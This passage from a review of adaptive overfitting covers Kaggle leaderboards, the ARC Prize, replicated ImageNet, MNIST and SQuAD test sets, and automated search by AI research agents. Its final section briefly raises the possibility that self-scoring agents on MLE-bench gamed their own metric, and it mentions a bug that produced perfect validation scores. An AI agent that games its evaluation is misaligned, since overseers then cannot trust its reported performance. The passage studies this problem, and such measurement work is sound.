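Roelofs and colleagues do not count any of these cases as adaptive overfitting. Their best argument is that the gap between public and private scores shrank among the very best submissions in these contests, whereas adaptation should have widened it. But theory predicts the most overfitting on small test sets, and leaving them out limits the finding to large contests with a random split.

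Another reviewer objected to treating the brain-recording contest as a flawed case. The organisers had put different people in the public and private parts, which is sensible because a model of this kind has to work on new people. Dividing the recordings at random would have made every model look better than it was. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is especially troublesome when two sets differ slightly. The 120 contests offer little evidence on such cases because most of them had random splits.

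The large gaps came almost exclusively from in-class contests, which teachers set up for their students, and many dated from 2019. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that these contests get less quality control than those with prize money. They also plotted the mean difference against test set size for 32 contests. Based on this plot, they propose 10,000 examples, public and private combined, as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but they add that a reliable recommendation would need a broader study.

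Chance alone would produce much the same plot. If 30% of the test set is public and a model is 90% accurate, the standard error of the gap between its public and private accuracy is 2.1 percentage points for a test set of 1,000 examples, 0.65 for 10,000 and 0.2 for 100,000. The guideline is therefore best read as the test-set size above which a two-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is much weaker than the Ladder mechanism's guarantee, which requires millions of examples for the same two-point margin.

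### What equal scores can hide

The comparison between public and private scores depends on the private set playing no part in training. Where entrants could download the test inputs, they could train on the private examples without knowing the answers, commonly by having one model label the test examples and then training a second model on those labels. The second model may do better on this test set than on new data. Because the public and private examples benefit equally, the gap between the two scores stays near zero and does not show the overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and assume that it was not widespread or had only small effects, but this assumption cannot be checked from the database.

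They also question whether limits on reusing a test set make machine learning more reliable. Their data are poorly suited to answering that, because Kaggle contests normally limit daily submissions and competitors without limits might behave differently.

The study covers only classification. It leaves out regression contests, where entrants predict a quantity, such as Walmart sales in the M5 contest. Analyzing those would require the individual predictions, because one very wrong prediction can dominate an entry's error. The data also end in 2019, before language models could write and submit entries by themselves. The study's advantage over collecting new test sets, as four of its authors had done for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, is that a random split rules out distribution shift as an explanation for a gap between public and private scores.

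### Why rankings move without overfitting

Kaggle's users usually judge a contest by its shake-up, the change in rankings when the private scores appear. A reviewer asked Roelofs and colleagues to report how stable the rankings were, but they declined because rankings can change a lot even when scores barely change.

A large shake-up between the public and private leaderboards is mainly a sign that the teams were close together, as a rough calculation shows. If 1,000 teams each submit one model without feedback, their true accuracies centre on 90% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the test set has 3,000 public and 7,000 private examples, the public leader will typically finish about 40th on the private leaderboard, with a score about 1.3 points below its public one. If the standard deviation is two points instead, the public leader will usually stay in the top five. These figures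 assume that the teams' chance errors are independent. Real shake-ups of this kind should be milder, because similar models make similar mistakes.

Shake-ups can still help to identify faulty contests. Roelofs and colleagues compared their results with a shake-up analysis by the Kaggle user Trotman and found that the problematic contests were generally the same in both. Typically, the split in these contests was not random, or competitors had found out which examples were public.

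Bönisch and Losaria later extended the comparison to June 2025 and to Kaggle contests of every kind. For a contest with N participants, they calculated

average discrepancy = (100/N) · Σ |public score − private score| / (highest public score − lowest public score).

The result was usually about 5–10%. If the public AUCs in a contest run from 0.50 to 0.95, this is a difference of 0.02 to 0.045 for each participant, more than Roelofs and colleagues typically found. But the two measures are not comparable, because Bönisch and Losaria's figure includes score changes from any cause. They ignore the direction of each difference, so luck adds to the figure instead of cancelling out. They also include contests split by date, in which the private data may simply be harder. In addition, one very bad entry can lower their figure by widening the range of scores.

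Two contests stood out in Bönisch and Losaria's data. In one, from the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted closing prices for hundreds of Nasdaq shares. Public scores approached perfection during the contest, while private scores, which came from real market data after submissions had closed, improved only slowly. Bönisch and Losaria attribute this to overfitting to the public leaderboard. However, near-perfect forecasts of share prices are hard to reach by tuning alone, so leaked answers are a more likely explanation, and the later market data may also have differed from the earlier data. The other contest, on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from MRI scans, had only about 310 samples. Its scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random guesses, so the ranking was mostly due to luck.

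### A hundred tasks scored ten thousand times

Kaggle's large contests provide little evidence about heavy reuse of a very small test set, but the ARC Prize is an example of it. Each of its tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and a program has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. From 2020 to 2024, four contests used the same 100 private tasks for both the scores that entrants saw during the contest and the final ranking.

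In *ARC Prize 2024*, their report on that year's contest, the organisers Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. The true number may be higher, because the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, though some may have failed to run. Even 10,000 scores would be 100 per task, compared with about eight per public example in the speech contest. If 10,000 unrelated programs could each solve 40% of such tasks on average, the luckiest would have scored about 59% on these 100.

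The contest had only one hidden set, so nobody could compare public and private scores. But the organisers also had 100 semi-private tasks, which they used to test systems that rely on commercial language models. The winner of the 2024 contest, a team called the ARChitects, solved 53.5% of the heavily reused private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the same system scored 56.0% on the semi-private tasks, which had given the contest's entrants no feedback. These scores show no sign of overfitting, but the standard error of the difference is about seven points and the two sets may not be equally hard, so overfitting of ten points could have gone unnoticed.

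The form of the answers may partly explain the apparent resilience. The majority-vote attack works because a random answer to a yes/no question is right half the time. A random grid is almost never right, so an attacker has nothing to combine. Entrants also never see the hidden tasks, because their programs run on Kaggle's machines without internet access. They learn only a total score, which helps them choose between methods but not between answers to a particular task.

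Scores on published tasks have been a less reliable guide to scores on hidden ones. ARC also has 400 public evaluation tasks that the organisers published with their answers, whereas the answers to Kaggle's public set stay secret. Chollet and colleagues tested seven systems on both these published tasks and the semi-private ones, and they regard a difference of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting. Six systems did better on the published tasks, by 3 to 15 points. Only the system by Akyürek and colleagues had a difference of more than ten points, scoring 62.8% on the published tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. Language models given only a simple prompt also did 3 to 7 points better on the published tasks, so part of the difference probably comes from easier tasks or from answers the models had seen in training.

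The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores across the research literature drop by 10–20% from public to private tasks. Only 13 of the 66 papers it covers give both scores, and the survey suggests that the real drop is larger. This would be the case if researchers tend to leave out disappointing private scores.

### Separate sets in 2025 and 2026

To fix this, the organisers stopped using the same tasks for feedback and for the final ranking. Their second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, came out in early 2025 with 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, based the running leaderboard on the semi-private tasks and chose the winners by their private scores. A submission attempts all 240 tasks in a single run of up to 12 hours, and the entrant sees only the semi-private result until the contest ends. The paper *Rules, Traces and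 Routing Statistics* (2026) was written before the 2026 contest ended, so it reports only semi-private scores.

The foundation also began requiring entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. In 2024 MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but forfeited the prize because it kept its method secret. The 2026 ARC Prize rules keep the sharing requirement for all tracks.

| Contest | Source of feedback | Source of final ranking | Entries | Highest private score |
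|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 100 private tasks | the same 100 tasks | 17,789 | 55.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 120 semi-private tasks | 120 private tasks | 15,154 | 24.03% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 120 semi-private tasks | 120 private tasks | 98,208, including a second track | 91.25% |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for 2025, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the entries and top score for 2026. Scores fell from 2024 to 2025 because the benchmark was harder, so the fall is not evidence for or against overfitting. In 2025 entrants made about 126 submissions for every semi-private task, more than the 100 scores per task on the old set, but the winners' scores came from tasks on which entrants had received no feedback during the contest.

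The organisers' list of the 2025 winners gives only private scores: 24.03%, 16.53%, 12.64%, 6.67% and 6.53%. It therefore cannot show how far those teams had adapted to the semi-private tasks. The fourth and fifth teams differ by only 0.14 percentage points, less than a fifth of one task.

Public and private scores from 2026 are also hard to match. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system with public leaderboard scores of 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the agent has to discover. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a private score of 72.56%. If Frieder's best submission was eligible and counted in the final ranking, its private score must have been at least three points below its public one. A drop of that size could easily be luck. *Schema* (2026)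 reports that ARC-AGI-3 has 55 private games, and if scores on single games have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average over 55 games has a standard error of almost five points.

The top ARC-AGI-2 score, 91.25% by Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, cannot be the result of adapting to private scores during the 2026 contest, because competitors could not see them. Teams that entered in both 2025 and 2026 could have adapted between contests if the private tasks stayed the same, since they knew how their earlier methods had done on them. This single extra round of feedback should in theory do far less harm than thousands of scores in sequence, but with only 120 tasks it could still favour some methods over others.

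Luck also affects who reaches the threshold for the main prize. Four teams solved more than 85% of the private tasks and shared a bonus of $150,000. With 120 tasks, a program that solves 82% of such tasks on average has about a one-in-five chance of reaching 85%.

A private set also cannot protect against training on very similar tasks, because such training raises public and private scores together. The winners of the 2025 contest, a team from NVIDIA, made heavy use of synthetic puzzles. Chollet and colleagues discuss a related problem, knowledge-dependent overfitting, in which a model does well because its training already covers the kind of task on the test. The foundation has now retired ARC-AGI-2 from its contests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* announced before the results that 2026 would be the benchmark's last year on Kaggle.

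## New test sets for old benchmarks

Kaggle normally keeps a private test set hidden until a contest ends, but many research benchmarks have only one test set, which researchers reuse for years. They can check for adaptive overfitting by collecting new examples with the original procedure and running existing models on them. No developer has had feedback on the new examples, so if reuse inflated the old scores, the new scores should be lower. The drop should be largest for recent models, whose developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

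### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has photographs in 1,000. For CIFAR-10, they took new pictures from the larger collection its makers had used, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to pick out those that showed the right object. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

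Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A straight line fits the relation between old and new accuracy well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A CIFAR-10 model with 90% accuracy on the old test set would get about 79% on the new images, and one with 95% would get about 88%. A five-point lead on the old test set therefore becomes a lead of more than eight points on the new one, whereas adaptive overfitting should shrink such leads. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) also points out that methods older than ImageNet, which cannot have adapted to it, lost about as much accuracy as recent ones.

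### Overfitted models or harder images

Let S be the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. The extra loss on the new test set has three parts:

L_S′(f) − L_S(f) = [L_D(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_D′(f) − L_D(f)] + [L_S′(f) − L_D′(f)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point at most. But nobody can measure L_D(f), because the new images come from D′, which may differ from D in unnoticed ways. It is therefore impossible to tell from a single model's drop how much is due to overfitting and how much to shift.

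Comparing many models helps because they had different opportunities to adapt to the original test set. If adaptation had mainly benefited recent models, older ones should have overtaken some of them on the new images, so a preserved ranking is evidence against that. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out adaptation that raised every model's score by about the same amount.

The slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because a harder test set can produce a slope above 1 without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, then

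Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v.

If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, u is 1 and v is negative. For each benchmark, one can then set v from a single model and predict the accuracy of the other models. The table does this with a ResNet, a common type of neural network, as the reference.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted from harder images alone |
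|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | reference |
| CIFAR-10 | Early neural network (cudaconvnet) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (before deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | reference |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.9% |
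| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.4% |

The predictions are within about one point of the results, so harder images alone can explain the steep line on CIFAR-10. The close fit is also evidence against much growth in overfitting over time. If two points of the best CIFAR-10 model's 98.4% came from adaptation, its true accuracy on the old distribution would be 96.4%, and its predicted accuracy on the new images would be about 91%, but it scored 95.5%. However, this argument applies only to differences between models, so the ResNet may also have gained from adaptation.

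Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labelled object, and built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. The version described above, which they matched to the original ImageNet, had an average selection frequency of 73%, and models averaged 11.8 points lower on it than on the original test set. When they required a selection frequency of at least 70% for every image, the average rose to 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. With the most frequently selected images, it was 2.1 points higher. The photographs in all three sets were correctly labelled, but accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest.

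Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because each selection frequency was a noisy measurement from only about ten workers. They compare the problem to tossing two-headed coins and fair coins ten times each, then keeping the fair coins that landed heads every time. Both groups have the same record, but the fair coins will show tails later. The Flickr candidates were probably worse on average than the ImageNet images, so a candidate with a high measured frequency was more likely to have been lucky. In the team's simplified model, the matched test set is a mixture of the intended images and unfiltered candidates, and with ten workers per image the unfiltered share could be about 29%.

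Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognise. After correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in their data were unexplained. Those 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting or from other differences between the two sets. They are a rough upper limit on the average adaptivity gap if the remaining differences did not make the new images easier.

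### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner test would use examples that were collected with the original test set but never used. MNIST, a 1994 collection of handwritten digits, came close to providing this. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) started from the US government scans used to make MNIST and reconstructed the image processing until their training digits matched the originals almost pixel for pixel. They could then test models on the other 50,000 digits, which no developer had used in 25 years of MNIST research.

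| Method | Error on the 10,000 published digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 (a 1990s image network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method had a slightly higher error on the lost digits, by at most about 0.4 points, and the ranking was almost the same. Overfitting could explain the consistent increase, but so could a slightly easier set of published digits, because every method was tested on the same 10,000. Those digits were not selected at random. About half came from only 48 employees of the Census Bureau, and Yadav and Bottou describe these as comparatively clean. The nearest-neighbours method has very few settings to tune and still did 0.24 points worse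 on the lost digits, which also suggests that the published ones were a little easier.

Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings should survive test-set reuse better than scores do. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong. Each error rate has a 95% margin of about 0.3 points, so the two ranges overlap. But because both classifiers were tested on the same digits, one can count only the cases where they disagree. If the first classifier alone gets 40 digits wrong and the second alone gets ten wrong, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and this conclusion would hold at 95% confidence even if it were one of 4,545 such comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the margin for the first classifier's error rate would be 0.5 points, too wide to separate the two. The calculation assumes comparisons planned in advance, so it does not protect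 against adaptation to the test set. Moritz Hardt's book on benchmarks, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, ahead of the evaluation of individual models.

### Question answering

The same holds outside images. SQuAD, released in 2016, tests how well programs answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out the right words. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made a new test set from 48 unused articles on the original's source list. They used the text as it stood in mid-2016 and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions, software and pay. SQuAD entrants upload their programs to a public platform, so the team could rerun more than 100 of them exactly as submitted.

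The score was F1, which measures how far the words in a program's answer overlap with those in the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and 95% of the programs were within 2.7 points. The slope of new scores against old was 0.92, so this time stronger programs lost slightly more. The best, XLNet, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while an older one fell from 77.2 to 76.5. Adaptive overfitting would also make stronger programs lose more, but Miller and colleagues found no evidence of it, because the points followed a straight line instead of levelling off.

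The researchers' own scores are a better argument. They answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 others, and their average score also fell by 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4, even though they had not tuned anything to the old test set. The new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers less consistent, and that alone could account for XLNet's drop.

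Miller and colleagues also used the same procedure on other kinds of text. Compared with the original test set, the programs lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. Human scores fell by no more than about 3 points on any of them. Changing the kind of text therefore lowered the programs' scores far more than any overfitting from almost four years of competition on one test set.

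### Fresh tests for language models

Three models in Miller and colleagues' collection stood out because their scores on SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public, did not match their scores on the hidden test set. Their developers had trained them on the development set. Language models can also be trained on benchmark questions by accident, which is called contamination, so a lower score on new questions need not come from test-set reuse or distribution shift.

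The best-known replication of this kind concerns GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that developers have long used to measure mathematical reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,000 new problems and checked that they were similar to the old ones in the number of steps needed and in how often people solved them. Several families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, though the relationship was loose. This suggests contamination, because ordinary adaptation would not require a model to remember the questions.

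The uneven drops also make it less likely that the new problems were simply harder, since harder problems should have lowered the scores of similarly able models by similar amounts. But some developers may have tuned their models more closely to GSM8K than others, so uneven drops alone cannot distinguish contamination from test-set reuse. A language-model benchmark can also be contaminated even if models keep the same ranking on new problems, because models trained on the same web pages could all have seen the same answers.

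New competitions offer a steady supply of fresh questions. *MathArena* (Balunović et al., 2025) tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems appear, and reports strong signs of contamination on a 2024 contest whose answers had been online for longer. This comparison is less exact than a replication because contest difficulty changes from year to year.

The good record of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may also not carry over to language-model benchmarks with many separate scores, which Allouah and Duchi found easier to attack.

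### Why ordinary reuse does so little harm

In the replications, the adaptivity gap could be a few points at most, while worst-case theory allows tens of points after enough submissions. One possible explanation is Blum and Hardt's suggestion that developers respond mainly to clear improvements. Researchers have also found reasons for the smaller gap in the models, the tasks and developers' habits.

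**Models make similar mistakes.** A union bound treats each new model as a separate chance of getting a luckily high score. But if two models are right and wrong on almost the same examples, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one will also overstate the accuracy of the other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this similarity for 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models got the same 27.8% of the images right and the same 4.7% wrong.

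For a test set of 50,000 images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of about 257,000 models are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Further assuming that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent raises it to about 100 million. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues concede that real models violate it, but argue that the violation probably makes the true number larger.

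All these figures are for models fixed in advance. If developers adapt their models to test results, similarity helps only if all the models they might have submitted fall into relatively few groups. Mania and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they do. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, 20 randomly chosen designs agreed on 97.5% of the images, and the number of models the test set could support rose about tenfold.

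**Many classes make guessing harder.** With m equally likely classes, a random answer is right only once in m tries, so the scores of random lists vary less and the majority-vote attack learns less from each one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set*, proved that for k submissions, n examples and m classes, and as long as k is smaller than about n/m, no attack without prior knowledge of the labels can gain more than about

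√(k / (n·m)),

leaving out logarithms. Reaching the same gain therefore takes at least about m times as many submissions as the yes/no bound would suggest. Their own practical attack gains only about √(k / (n·m²)), and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) takes up the problem they left open, of how overfitting depends on all three numbers.

Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, starting from a model with about 75% accuracy. They focused on the images where the model was least confident and guessed only among its top few answers. With 5,000 submissions, their best attack overfitted by about 3 points. A majority vote on a yes/no task with the same number of submissions and examples would gain about 10 points, though that attack starts from random guesses and so has more room to improve.

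The attack also shows the limits of using the number of classes to explain small gaps. A good model narrows 1,000 classes down to two or three plausible ones for each image, which makes the task almost a yes/no one again. Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend treating n as the number of hard examples and m as the number of plausible answers to each. The number of classes also cannot explain the small gaps in Kaggle's yes/no contests.

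**Developers use only part of the feedback.** The worst-case analyst remembers every score and uses it optimally. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt describe more ordinary analysts by how their state of knowledge changes after each score. A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent results. If two such analysts start with different knowledge and then see the same score, the difference between them shrinks by at least a factor λ, which is less than 1. After t rounds with one question each, the error is at most about

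√( K · log t / n ), where K is about log(1/(1−λ)) / log(1/λ).

With λ = 0.5, K is 1, and with λ = 0.9 it is about 22. For 10,000 rounds and λ = 0.9, the bound is about seven times smaller than the general √(t/n) bound, ignoring constants. As λ approaches 1, the analyst forgets less and less, and the advantage disappears. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for a "conservative" analyst, who forms a view early and gives less and less weight to later scores.

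Arora and Zhang call the idea that developers forget old results interesting but ultimately untestable, and add that it does not tell anyone how to avoid or recognise overfitting. The idea also fits a single developer better than a whole field, because a setting that someone chose for its test score can remain in shared code long after everyone has forgotten why it was chosen.

**Successful methods have short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang propose a limit on how much a particular model can have overfit the test set. They imagine a referee who knew everything about machine learning when the test set was created and then fell asleep, like Rip van Winkle. The limit depends on how many bits of instructions the referee would need to reproduce the model's result. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough for a technique that was already well known. Batch normalisation was invented later and needs a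 full explanation, because it may have become popular by doing well on the test set. The instructions can omit the network's millions of trained weights, because the referee can train a new network from a random start.

The referee knows nothing about the test set, so everything the final model owes to it must pass through the instructions. There are at most 2^b instructions of b bits, and a union bound over all of them gives, with probability 1 − δ,

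L_D(f) ≤ L_S(f) + √( 2 ln 2 · p(1−p) · (b + log₂(C/δ)) / n ).

Here C is the maximum length allowed, and p is the value of the whole right-hand side, found by solving the equation. Arora and Zhang wrote instructions for two well-known ImageNet models and counted one bit for each character of English. They set n = 50,000, C = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, and measured top-5 error. They counted in two ways because AlexNet's developers had worked with the 2010 version of the data, so the referee could arguably already know AlexNet's recipe.

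| Model | Measured error | Bits if the referee knows AlexNet | Limit on true error | Bits if not | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 | 7.39% | 729 | 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 | 8.08% | 741 | 9.55% |

These limits are far tighter than the general bounds for adaptive reuse, which are too loose to be useful after as many evaluations as ImageNet has had. But the tighter limits still allow an adaptivity gap of 2.9 to 4 points for ResNet-152, several times the 0.8-point difference between the two models. The limits also depend on how the length of the instructions is counted. At ten bits per English word, the longer instructions for ResNet-152 take 1,032 bits, and the limit rises to 9.49%. More recently, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* tested the idea directly by having AI agents rebuild models from very short instructions.

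## Experiments on overfitting by automated search

The studies of Kaggle contests and rebuilt test sets mostly concern people, who make a few submissions a day. A program can try hundreds of candidates overnight and respond to every score, so it may overfit faster. Automated search is also easier to study, because researchers can save every candidate the program tried, grade them on data it never used, and run the search again. In most of these experiments, the search adapts to a validation set, and researchers use separate held-out data to measure how much of the improvement is real.

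### Tuning with Bayesian optimisation

Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) compares two automatic ways of choosing an algorithm and its hyperparameters. Random search draws each configuration independently. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the validation scores so far and uses it to propose the next configuration. Only Bayesian optimisation adapts to the validation set, so random search serves as a control.

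The Leiden University team used 48 classification and 16 regression datasets. From each large dataset they took 1,000 examples for training and 500 for validation, and kept the rest for testing. They split the smaller datasets 40/20/40. Each search tried 250 configurations, and they ran each kind of search 100 times on every dataset.

Their measure of overfitting is the test loss minus the validation loss, averaged over the 100 runs. They applied it in two ways:

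- To the configuration with the best validation score so far, which is the one a user would keep. This figure includes plain luck as well as adaptation.
- To whatever configuration the search proposed at step i, good or bad. Random search should average zero here at every step, so a steady rise under Bayesian optimisation must come from adaptation.

After 250 steps, the accuracy of the configuration that Bayesian optimisation would keep was too high by an average of 3.3 percentage points on two-class datasets and 2.9 points on multiclass datasets, with a median of 2.3 for both. The second measure rose significantly over the run on 41 of the 48 classification datasets (25 of 29 two-class and 16 of 19 multiclass), even after a strict correction for multiple tests, but on only three of the 16 regression datasets. Schröder and colleagues do not explain the difference. A few very large errors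 can dominate a regression score, so a trend may exist there but be harder to detect.

The number of significant results shows how common adaptive overfitting was but not how large it was, because with 100 runs per dataset even a small trend is enough for significance. On the adult dataset, the last configurations proposed by Bayesian optimisation were about 0.8 points worse on the test data than on the validation data, while the one a user would keep was 2.2 points worse. Adaptation therefore explains perhaps a third of the inflation on this dataset, and picking the luckiest score explains the rest. Ten-fold cross-validation, which trains ten models and validates each on a different tenth of the data, reduced the two gaps to 0.5 and 1.3 points.

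More validation data reduced overfitting more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. With 100 validation examples, the configuration from Bayesian optimisation had 1.1 times the overfitting of the one from random search, and with 5,000 examples it had 3.3 times as much. Bayesian optimisation still found better models, so adapting to the validation scores was worthwhile despite the extra overfitting.

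### How much a poor final choice costs an agent

AI agents search over whole programs instead of a fixed list of settings. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied this search with AIRA-dojo, a framework they built at Meta. They used the 22 low-complexity contests from MLE-bench, the offline collection of old Kaggle contests. An agent drafted programs, fixed their bugs and improved the promising ones for 24 hours. The agent also wrote the code in each program that estimated its performance by five-fold cross-validation, and it submitted the program with the best estimate.

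In runs of the older agent AIDE, the medal rate implied by these estimates kept rising through the day, while the real one levelled off and then fell slightly. To measure how much relying on the estimates lowered the medal rate, Toledo and colleagues regraded the candidates with the test answers, which the agents normally never see. Using test scores only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the search method (their introduction gives 9 to 13). Using them to guide the whole search as well brought the total gain to 9.4 points for a tree search, 12.4 for an evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for two greedy methods that always extend the best program so far. For the tree and evolutionary searches, nearly all the loss came from the final choice, because the agents had often written a medal-winning program but submitted another one.

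A better way of choosing programs could not recover all of this loss, because selecting by test score also selects for luck on the test examples. Similarly, counting the best of eight attempts doubled o1-preview's medal rate without improving any attempt. Toledo and colleagues suggest submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting whichever does best on the test. This gained about 10 points, but the gain may also partly reflect luck. The figures count lost medals, not the difference between a program's validation score and its true performance, so they are not adaptivity gaps.

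Toledo and colleagues call the problem overfitting, but their set-up allows another explanation. Each program came with its own evaluation code, so two programs' scores were not necessarily comparable. A program could beat a better one because its evaluation code had a bug or split the data in a lucky way, even if it had not adapted to particular examples.

### Fixed splits and hidden labels

Many of the same researchers tested that explanation in their next agent. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, took evaluation away from the agent. Before the search they divided each contest's labelled data at random into three parts and kept the division for every candidate and every run:

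1. The agent trained its models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program graded each candidate on another 10%, the search set. The agent saw the score but never the labels.
3. The last 10%, the selection set, decided which candidate to submit. Neither the agent nor the search had access to it.

They ran the agent on 30 MLE-bench contests of mixed difficulty, using eight GPUs in parallel. They compared it with a version in which the agents scored themselves as before. The table shows the average percentile rank on the human leaderboards.

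| Evaluation | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed splits, hidden labels | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

In their discussion, Hambardzumyan and colleagues report gains of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the gains calculated from their results table. The self-scoring agents made no progress between the first day and the third, while the others continued to improve. The researchers conclude that noise in the evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused the decline in earlier work.

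Their best evidence comes from comparing submissions chosen on the search set with submissions chosen on the untouched selection set. Adaptive overfitting should appear on a fixed search set, because every candidate is scored on the same examples. If it had been serious, the submissions chosen on the selection set would have had clearly better test results. The two methods gave almost the same test results, and both kept improving for 72 hours.

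The timing supports the same conclusion. Overfitting from reuse should start small and grow with the number of scores, but self-scoring agents were already 16.5 points behind after three hours. Each average in the table has a standard error of about 4 points, so the apparent growth to 19.7 could be chance.

The ablation removed the fixed splits, hidden labels, outside grading and separate selection set all at once, so it cannot show how much of the loss came from lucky splits, faulty evaluation code or agents that gamed their own metric. The researchers describe one bug that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data, after which the search could make no more progress. The experiment also does not show that the search scores were accurate, because scores can be several points too high and still rank the candidates correctly.

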